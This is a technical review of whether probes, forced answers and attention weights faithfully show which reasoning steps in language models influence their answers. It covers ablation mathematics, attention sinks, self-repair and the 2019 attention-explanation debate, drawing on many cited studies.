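Other checks leave more room for doubt. Hidden states from an untrained network also gave better-than-chance accuracy, so some of the signal must come from simple properties of the text, such as wording or position. Nikankin and colleagues describe splitting the data by step, so steps from one trace could appear in both the training and test sets. Hidden states from a different model given the same trace also predicted the labels about as well as those of the model that wrote it. They take this as a sign that models share a general concept of importance. It could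 also mean that the probe is detecting a kind of sentence any capable reader would notice, rather than information specific to the model's own reasoning.

Nikankin and colleagues also changed one step at a time, leaving the rest of the trace intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its hidden states with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the answer didn't meaningfully change. They attribute this to redundancy, which lets the model recover what it needs from other steps. The label "important" therefore means that the model needs the step once most of the others are gone. It doesn't predict that deleting the step from the full trace would change the answer, or measure what would happen if the model wrote a replacement and continued from there.

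### Labels from forced answers

Scores based on answer probabilities can also serve as training labels. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut a trace after each sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and make the model answer at once. They compare each forced answer with the one the model gives after the full trace, whether or not that answer is correct. The model's confidence is the probability of the first token of its answer, and the threshold is halfway between its confidence with no reasoning and with all of it. If these are 0.10 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.50, and each sentence gets one of three labels:

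- "No guess" if confidence is 0.50 or lower.
- "Mid-guess" if confidence is higher but the answer differs from the final one.
- "Final guess" if confidence is higher and the answer matches.

Confidence tends to rise suddenly. In 3,119 traces from the model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment boundary. It came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, but after only 13% to 23% in traces from one of Google's Gemma models. Scalena and colleagues describe the steps after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

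Like CPMI, this measure can miss an earlier plan that made the answer possible.

To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. However, the traces with early changes also stopped at the boundary, while those with late changes kept all the original reasoning before it. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. So the later steps can affect the answer if they contain errors, even though the model can do without them.

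Finding the boundary this way takes a separate forced answer for every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the three labels from the hidden states at the ends of recent sentences. They trained it on mathematics problems, keeping the test questions separate, and stopped the reasoning once the probe had predicted "final guess" twice in a row. The figures for new problems from the same dataset are:

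| Model | Found at the boundary or within two steps | Stopped too early | Never found | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 48% |

The largest saving, 55%, came from the model on which the probe was least reliable. The paper's conclusion gives a lower figure, "up to 35%". On other datasets, including logic puzzles and science questions, savings ranged from 6% to 55%.

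Shortening the reasoning also lowers accuracy somewhat. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the first "final guess" saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Stopping at a fixed percentage of the trace did worse in all these tests, so the probe adapts to the individual trace.

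### Information that can be decoded and information the model uses

Scalena and colleagues reason that if a model is aware of its commitment boundary, stopping there should preserve accuracy. But preserved accuracy doesn't show that the model is aware of the boundary, because stopping works as long as the probe can decode the boundary from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses that information. Similarly, ReProbe can find wrong steps even if nothing in the model responds to the signal it reads.

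*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates the difference between information that probes can read from hidden states and information that the model uses. It studies models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the correct structure is always known. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested and how far apart matching brackets were, but removing the parts of the hidden states that these probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

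For written reasoning, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a trace will end correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, it ranks the correct one higher 95% of the time, and 79% of the time after only the first step. A classifier that uses the text of that step does so 59% of the time. The researchers then copied hidden states from correct traces into incorrect ones. Accuracy fell to 0% because the output became incoherent, and they concluded that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. That conclusion seems too strong, because the copying disrupted the model too badly to show what changing the error signal alone would do.

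*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a narrower and more informative intervention. It breaks a true-or-false probe down into separate features of the hidden states and removes selected ones. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features that best matched the probe's weights. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses.

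Hidden states can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little relevant information from them. In models that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer hidden states changed the models' answers, although probes could recover little about the count from those states.

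## Conditions under which an attention weight equals a causal effect

We can calculate the exact effect of removing one position from a single attention head, and that effect depends on more than the position's attention weight. Attention weights still seem safer than probes, which may read information from the hidden states that the model never uses, because each head multiplies its value vectors by the weights.

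### What removing one position does

A head's output o is the weighted sum of its value vectors. Take one position with weight a and value vector v. If we set its weight to zero and leave the others alone, its term drops out of the sum:

change in output = −a · v

Setting the value vector to zero has the same effect. In both cases, the remaining weights add up to 1 − a instead of 1.

Another common intervention hides the position before the softmax. As *WISH* (2026) shows, the softmax then shares out the lost weight among the other positions in proportion to the weights they already had. This amounts to dividing each remaining weight by 1 − a, so the new output is (o − a · v) / (1 − a). Subtracting o gives:

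change in output = a / (1 − a) · (o − v)

In *CAOTE*, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) prove this result and use it to choose which tokens a model can drop from its memory. The factor a / (1 − a) grows without limit as a approaches 1, but the change in output doesn't, because o also approaches v. If u is the output the head would produce from the other positions alone, then o = a · v + (1 − a) · u, and the change is a · (u − v).

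A researcher can also swap in a value vector w from another text, which changes the output by a · (w − v). All three interventions therefore follow one pattern:

change in output = a × (whatever takes the place of v − v)

The replacement is zero in the first case, the average of the other positions in the second, and w in the third. The attention weight is only one of the two factors, and the other depends on the intervention. The weight ranks positions correctly if the other factor is about the same size for all of them.

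*Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) proves that if a system discards tokens without looking at their value vectors, the information left in memory doesn't determine the size of the resulting error, which could be arbitrarily large. Trained models are less extreme. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that the lengths of value vectors in BERT, an early transformer, typically varied by about 22% around their mean (measured after the head's output matrix). The tokens whose vector lengths differ much more from the mean tend to be those that receive the most attention.

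### An attention sink

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to something. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the surplus attention goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) covers other explanations, including the theory that sinks act as a built-in bias.

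In the following example, single numbers stand in for value vectors. The head's output is 0.09 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.09.

| | Weight | Value vector | Change if zeroed | Change if hidden, with the rest renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.1 | −0.09 | +8.91 |
| Step A | 0.05 | 10 | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| Step B | 0.05 | 10 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Zeroing the sink has almost no effect, while zeroing either step has more than five times as much. Hiding the sink has 19 times the effect of hiding a step, because the head then puts all its weight on the two steps. The sink's weight helps the model by keeping the output small, even though the sink contributes almost no content.

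In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern in a small model they trained to leave some tokens unchanged. Those tokens gave 99.29% of their attention to a sink whose value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. Zeroing the sink left the model's error at 0.019. Hiding the sink and renormalising raised the error to 0.144, and giving it an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500.

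In large language models, the gap between attention and contribution is smaller but still considerable. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, report that the first token receives 71% of the attention in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but supplies only 14% of the output. (They print identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

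However, small effects on individual heads can add up. As Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They found that this vector points slightly away from the others, and argue that it cancels noise from the many tokens that each receive a little attention.

Some sinks also carry content, so high attention to a sink does not prove low influence either. Fesser and colleagues found sinks in image models with value vectors of ordinary length, and zeroing those changed the output substantially. In several models that process both images and text, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. Gemma-4 was an exception. Its sinks had ordinary value vectors, and removing them sharply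 changed the output's direction.

A token may also receive high attention because of its position. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot-control model that pays extra attention to the first and last of its 50 action tokens. Most of this extra attention disappeared when the model's position encoding was removed. Zeroing or hiding the two tokens changed the robot's success rate by less than four percentage points, and replacing the directions of their value vectors with directions from another scene lowered it by three to seven points. The same replacement on two other tokens lowered it by 28 points. Part of this difference may arise because the robot carries out the actions for both of those other tokens, but for only one of the two high-attention tokens.

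The first token of a reasoning model's input usually belongs to the prompt, so it doesn't enter any step's score directly. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that periods, commas and separator tokens in BERT also combine large weights with short value vectors. If the same is true in reasoning models, a step with a lot of punctuation could score too high.

### An early result copied into a summary

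In the task of adding the numbers from 1 to 40, suppose the model works out 820 in step 4 and repeats it in a later summary. The final answer gives 0.60 of its attention to the summary and 0.02 to step 4. The summary in turn gave 0.80 of its attention to step 4. If we treat each weight as the share of information passed on, then:

- direct influence of step 4 = 0.02
- influence through the summary = 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
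- total influence = 0.50

The total effect is 25 times the attention that step 4 receives from the answer. Attention from the answer therefore tracks the direct effect better than the total effect, and it may rank the step that produced the result below the sentence that repeats that result.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) measured this difference in a model that makes predictions from tables, where some columns cause others. Attention to a column tracked the strength of its direct effect on the target. Attention correlated negatively with total effects in every layer, because the columns with the largest total effects tended to be distant causes that received little attention in late layers. Attention was also the same for columns that raised the target and columns that lowered it, so it did not indicate the sign of an effect.

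### Two steps that state the same fact

Suppose steps 3 and 7 both state a fact that the answer needs. A head gives each step a weight of 0.45, and both have a value vector of 10. The remaining 0.10 goes to positions with a value vector of 0, so the head's output is 9. Later layers produce the right answer whenever this output is above 4.

| | Output if zeroed | Output if hidden, with the rest renormalised | Answer |
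|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 9.0 | 9.0 | Right |
| One of the steps | 4.5 | 8.2 | Right |
| Both steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | Wrong |

Both steps receive plenty of attention, but removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. The attention score accurately shows what the head reads, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a single step. Single removals are also misleading, because they suggest that the model needs neither step. Nikankin and colleagues found that changing one step of a full trace rarely affected the answer, which fits this pattern.

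The backup can also lie inside the network. After researchers remove a head, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. The best-known case involves a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

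Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup component can match an irrelevant one in every measurement on the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. In their tests, scores from the intact model ranked a backup head above another head 58% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their method, which removes the three main heads and then measures how much more each remaining head matters, ranked the backup head higher 94% of the time. To use this method, researchers must already know which heads to remove in the first step.

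Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later-layer heads of a 1-billion-parameter model, but removing those heads still had a small, noticeable effect. Self-repair can also have more than one source. In the GPT-2 Small case, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name and suppress it less once the main heads are removed.

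Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were generally opposing the signal before the damage, rather than switching on after it. They varied the strength of a true-or-false signal in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. This is good evidence that these components don't suddenly switch on, but it comes mostly from one simple task.

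Their work also shows why "removing" a component is ambiguous. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for a matching false one, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the activation to 0 pushes it past the value for "false" instead of removing the signal. Replacing it with the dataset average or a value from another prompt changes the signal by a different amount, which varies from case to case. Replacing a reasoning step with filler or a step from another trace may have the same problem.

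### The conditions for a faithful proxy

The derivation above covers the change in one head's output. To estimate the effect on the final answer, we also need to know how strongly the answer responds to that output. If g is the gradient of the outcome with respect to the head's output, and r is whatever takes the place of v, then for small changes:

effect on the outcome ≈ sum over heads of a × g · (r − v)

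Attention ranks steps correctly if the factor g · (r − v) is about the same for every step and nothing important happens outside the formula. In practice, this means:

1. The value vectors are comparable. They differ from their replacement by a similar amount and in a direction that matters to the answer.
2. Later layers use the head's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in deeper layers, heads that gave more attention to the first token mattered less when removed. Such a head may still favour some steps over others, with little effect on the answer.
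3. There are few indirect paths from the step to the answer. This condition matters if the goal is to predict the total effect.
4. There is no backup route, either through another step or through another part of the model.
5. The head suits the task. Many heads track wording or position, and AttnPO found only a few that reliably preferred necessary steps to redundant ones.

A score can still rank steps correctly under some violations if they affect all steps equally. For example, a sink that takes 90% of a head's attention doesn't change the order of the steps. Researchers can check value vectors and gradients from a single run, but they need interventions to rule out a backup route.

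### What averaging does

A step attention score also combines many heads and tokens, and the ranking of steps can depend on how they are combined. Softmax normalises each head separately, so a plain average counts a head with a tiny output as much as one with a large output. Suppose head A gives step 1 a weight of 0.6 and step 2 a weight of 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The averages are 0.35 and 0.40, which puts step 2 first. If the value vectors have a length of 10 in head A and 1 in head B, multiplying each weight by that length and adding the results gives 6.1 for step 1 and 1.7 for step 2, which reverses the ranking.

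Averaging over the attending tokens can hide a step that only a few tokens attend to, even when their attention is decisive. If one token in a 200-token solution gives a step 0.8 of its attention and the others give it none, the step's average is 0.004. A step that receives 0.01 from every token has an average 2.5 times as high.

The choice of tokens to average over also matters. In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) tried to predict which heads would be most active while a model wrote a response. On programming problems, the rank correlation was 0.41 when they used the first generated token, which was often formatting, and 0.77 when they used the first token with content. They based their measure of activity on attention, so the result concerns consistency rather than causal influence.

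How to account for step length depends on the intervention. Zeroing a whole step removes the weighted sum of all its value vectors, so the total attention to its tokens is the natural measure. Dividing that total by the step's length estimates the effect per token. A 50-token step with a total of 0.5, all on one crucial token, scores 0.01, while a five-token step with a total of 0.1 scores 0.02. Dividing by length may be a sensible way to decide which text to cut when the aim is to save tokens, but it doesn't show which step the answer depends on more.

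### Adding the length and direction of value vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector after it has passed through the head's output matrix. This norm-weighted score exactly equals the size of the change in the head's output when we zero one position's contribution. In BERT, using this score removed most of the apparent importance of separator tokens, because their larger attention weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69).

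The score doesn't match the other interventions. In the sink example, it gives the sink 0.09, although hiding the sink changes the output by 8.91. A better score for hiding a token is the length of the vector a / (1 − a) · (o − v), which Goel and colleagues use. Go and Park also pass this vector through the head's output matrix.

Length also doesn't reflect direction, so two value vectors that cancel each other out can both score highly. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how far each weighted value vector points along the output. For all tokens except the first, attention alone explained 45% of the variance in this contribution. Attention and length together explained 58%, while attention and direction together explained 83%.

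They then tested the scores by zeroing the value vectors of selected tokens in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their contribution score best identified the tokens the models needed, and raw attention did worst. The test used the kind of intervention that the score describes, and the main comparison excluded sinks from removal. The score also measures effects only up to the layer's output, so it can't show whether later layers use what the head adds.

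### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to include indirect paths. In each layer, they average the attention over all heads and give equal weight to the token's own previous state, which the residual stream carries forward. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow that can pass through them.

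Suppose the summary attends to step 4 with weight 0.8 in the first layer, and the answer attends to the summary with weight 0.8 in the second. The answer never attends to step 4 directly, so step 4's direct attention score is 0. Mixing halves both weights to 0.4, so rollout gives step 4 a score of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and flow gives it 0.4.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the average rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, the correlations with a gradient-based measure were much lower, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The improvement over raw attention may therefore depend on the simple model and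 task.

Both methods ignore value vectors and what the feed-forward networks do to the information, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as describing its own approximation, not how hidden states change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) adds that rollout gives the same scores whichever answer we want to explain.

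In models that write text, tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow scores will therefore favour the start of the text unless researchers correct for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and measured how well it found the text relevant to a question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. Flow is also impractical for long traces, since doubling the number of tokens multiplies its running time by about 16.

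Rollout also misses influence that passes through the tokens the model generates, which is particularly important for reasoning. When the model writes "820" in the summary, step 4 influences which token it chooses. That token then becomes new input, and no attention weight represents the link between the choice and the input. Rollout can trace information between hidden states in a finished text, but it can't show how the text would have differed if step 4 had been different.

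### Weighting attention by gradients

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by the gradient of a chosen outcome with respect to that weight. Since the head's output is a sum of terms a · v, this gives:

score = a × g · v

This quantity is, apart from its sign, the first-order estimate of how zeroing the position would change the outcome. It accounts for the value vector's length and direction and for how later layers use the output. Unlike raw attention, it can also distinguish a step that supports the answer from one that opposes it.

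The score still describes only the effect of a small change to the existing text. In the sink example, the score is close to zero, although hiding the sink has a large effect. In the example with two statements of the same fact, the output of 9 is so far above the threshold of 4 that a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is close to zero and both steps look irrelevant.

Choosing better weights for the heads doesn't solve this problem either. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which learns those weights from ablation results, states that attention doesn't capture interactions between tokens. Removing steps in pairs would reveal the duplicated fact, but a 100-step trace has 4,950 pairs to test.

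## Recorded cases where attention and causal influence diverge

Researchers reported gaps between attention and causal influence in 2019, before today's reasoning models existed. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which update a hidden state as they read a text word by word. The network usually read the text in both directions, and an attention layer then combined its hidden states into one vector for the prediction.

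### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on tasks including judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital records and answering questions about news articles. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

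The first test compared attention with two measures of each word's importance: how much the output changed when that word alone was deleted, and an estimate from gradients. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Where the table gives a range, the result differed between the two classes.

| Task | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients | Attention and gradients, words processed separately |
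|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News questions | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.30 means that attention and deletion put about 65% of word pairs in the same order. Agreement is much higher in the last column, which comes from a simpler model where each hidden state depends on only one word. This supports Jain and Wallace's explanation that in a recurrent network, the hidden state at one word also contains information from other words, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone.

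The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. For patients with diabetes, however, changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words decide those cases.

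Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, hid inputs to the attention layer and renormalised the remaining weights. Their main models sorted questions by topic or reviews by rating, and the final attention layer combined sentences. Hiding the most attended sentence usually had more effect than hiding a random one, but in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither changed the classification. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences in a text may each be enough to classify it correctly, which would violate the condition that a step has no backup.

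They then hid inputs one after another until the classification changed. In each of the 16 models that mixed context into the hidden states, choosing inputs by gradient took fewer removals than choosing by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it took more. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### Which comparisons are fair

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's first test but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real model must compute all its attention weights with one set of parameters. A two-way classifier also reduces a film review of about 179 tokens to a single number, and many different weightings can produce it.

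Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its answer. Their argument defends attention as a plausible explanation, but a label meant to show which steps influenced an answer has to be faithful.

Their baselines are more useful here. When they retrained the models with equal attention weights, the F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. These models perform almost as well without learned attention weights, so they are a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied widely between copies, which makes the very different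 weights Jain and Wallace found less surprising.

Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one adversary's attention differed from the original's by 0.615, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, while its F1 score of 0.905 was as good as the original's. A complete model can therefore make similar predictions with very different attention.

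But the original weights were more informative than the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets to a simple model that processed each word separately. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's. The original weights had identified useful words. The adversary probably managed without attending to those words because its hidden states carried information from them to the positions it did attend to.

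Later papers questioned both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary had to copy the original model's mistakes, which may have pushed it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that divergence can also arise because the weights themselves carry information. In principle, a model could signal one class by attending to a comma and another by attending to a full stop, although neither mark matters to the answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which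 researchers then need to test by intervention.

Mixed hidden states are also a problem in today's transformers. A late step's hidden states can contain the results of earlier steps, so a model that attends to the late step may be using an early one. The 2019 correlations are less applicable to current models. They came from classifiers that had only one or two attention layers, with one set of weights each, and mostly chose between a few classes. A current model has hundreds of heads and writes long texts, so the old correlations don't show how well attention ranks reasoning steps.

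### A transformer trained on elliptic curves

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found a clear mismatch between attention and causal influence in a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters. The model predicts whether an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, has rank 0 or 1, which determines whether it has finitely or infinitely many rational points. It is right about 99% of the time. Its input for each curve is a list of 128 numbers, and the number at each prime position reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo that prime.

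For 200 pairs of curves, one of rank 0 and one of rank 1, Konda copied the hidden state at one position from the model's run on the first curve into its run on the second. An effect of 1 would mean that this change alone made the output match the output for the rank-0 curve.

| Position | Effect of copying | Place by effect | Attention from one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | 1st | below 0.01 |
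| 13 | 0.031 | 2nd | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 3rd | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 4th | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | 5th | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | outside the top ten | 0.101 |

Attention reflected the broad pattern of causal influence. The model attended more to prime positions than to others, and seven of the ten most influential positions were primes. Attention was a much less reliable guide to the influence of individual primes.

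Konda doesn't identify which condition failed. The attention figures come from one of the four heads in the first layer, so position 31 may receive more attention from other heads. The value vectors may differ too. The effects are small, and Konda reports them without margins of error, so the ranking of positions 31 and 13 may not be reliable.

The result for 11 is harder to explain. Konda found that several of the model's most informative neurons weight each prime p almost in proportion to log(p)/p, which is 0.22 for 11 and 0.20 for 13. The two should therefore matter about equally, but copying position 13 had at least three times the effect of copying position 11.

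### Increasing attention to function words

Another way to test attention is to change it and see whether the model's predictions change. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this in four language models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax in every head, because they suspected that these tokens help the model carry context forward. Average attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. These are relative increases, so the share of all attention that moved was smaller.

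GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant improvement. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did up to 5.0 percentage points worse, but Dangal and Shakya ran that test with only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points over short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points over longer ones, for a net change of about zero.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive. This corresponds to the condition on value vectors. Their evidence is that inserting commas near clause boundaries damaged GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the target word fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with content words. But they inserted the content words at random positions, so placement could explain the difference.

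The null results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five places back, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They report the outcome as a change in "degradation", which they use for both attention fading with distance and predictions getting worse. Their description of the experiment doesn't make clear which they measured, and only measuring predictions would test behaviour.

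They also argue that fading attention doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. In this test, the model had to rank the right name above three others, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Their own figures at 80 tokens point the other way:

| Model | Fall in attention | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 89.7% | 58.5% |
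| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Among the three models, the less a model's attention faded, the more facts it retrieved. This is weak evidence that attention matters, because there are only three models and they also differ in size and design.

### The message that received the most attention

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model tasks with a command-line tool that always failed. After at least five failures, once the model's uncertainty had risen, they inserted one of five messages or none. Some messages gave technical advice, and others reassured the model and said it could stop. One was a word-by-word scramble of the reassuring first-person message. They measured behaviour on 50 tasks and attention on the 36 tasks with data on all five messages.

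| Message | Words | Attention to the message | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention, but the model abandoned no more tasks with it than with no message. Only the reassuring first-person message had a large effect, although it ranked third in attention.

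Santana and Vico argue that surprise explains the order of attention, because the model attends more to unusual wording. That would violate the condition that a head suits the task. Judging by word counts from the published messages, length may be a simpler explanation for much of the order. The attention figures must be totals per message, because 24 or more tokens can't average 0.25 each when the weights add up to 1. Among the four coherent messages, the total rises with length. Length doesn't explain why the scrambled message received more attention than the original, which has the same words, so surprise may account for that difference.

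The attention figures are averages over all the heads in a single layer. The model has seven other layers with ordinary attention and 24 with a different form. Influence could pass through any of these layers, so the study doesn't show which condition failed.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. The impersonal reassuring message had little effect on how often the model gave up, but it did influence what the model wrote. When the model gave up, its closing remarks often referred to the "system notice".

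*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports the converse: attention was nearly identical when behaviour differed. The researchers told a model not to use a particular word. Under the conditions where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received average attention of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so attention in a few heads could still have differed.

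### Routing between layers

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a related kind of weight in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The model learns softmax weights that determine how much each layer takes from earlier stages of the network, instead of adding each layer's output to the residual stream. These weights route information between layers at the same token position, not between tokens, so the study is only an analogy for attention to reasoning steps.

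Javadov tested the model on 200 questions that required looking up a value in a short list. He removed the weight on each source of information in turn, renormalised the remaining weights and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. The model's layers are grouped into blocks, and "current state" means the block in progress.

| Source | Weight in attention | Cost of removal | Weight in feed-forward networks | Cost of removal |
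|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current state | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward networks, the current state had well over twice the weight of the input embeddings but only a fifth of their effect on log-probability. The effect of the input embeddings was a fall of 6.38, which divides the probability by about 590. The effect of the current state was a fall of 1.25, which divides it by about 3.5.

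Javadov doesn't establish why the weights misrank the sources. Javadov mentions a backup route as a possible reason. The sources' vectors may also differ in size or direction.

As a control, Javadov ran an ordinary model with routing weights set by a fixed formula, which gave the current state 84% of the weight regardless of the input. Removing that source worsened performance by 8.24, and removing any other had almost no effect. The largest weight marked the most important source, although the model had never learned the weights. Agreement between a weight and one ablation therefore doesn't show that the model learned to favour that source.

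### Real and shuffled reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried to separate attention to the content of reasoning from attention to its position. They measured the attention that the final-answer token gives to the whole chain of thought, then shuffled the sentences and measured it again. They report an attention "drop" for each version, which they don't define precisely. If the drop was at least 7 percentage points larger with the real reasoning, they classified the attention as semantic, and otherwise as positional. The table gives the difference between the two drops, from 50 examples per task:

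| Model | Mathematics | Sentiment | Common sense | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 7 | 19 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

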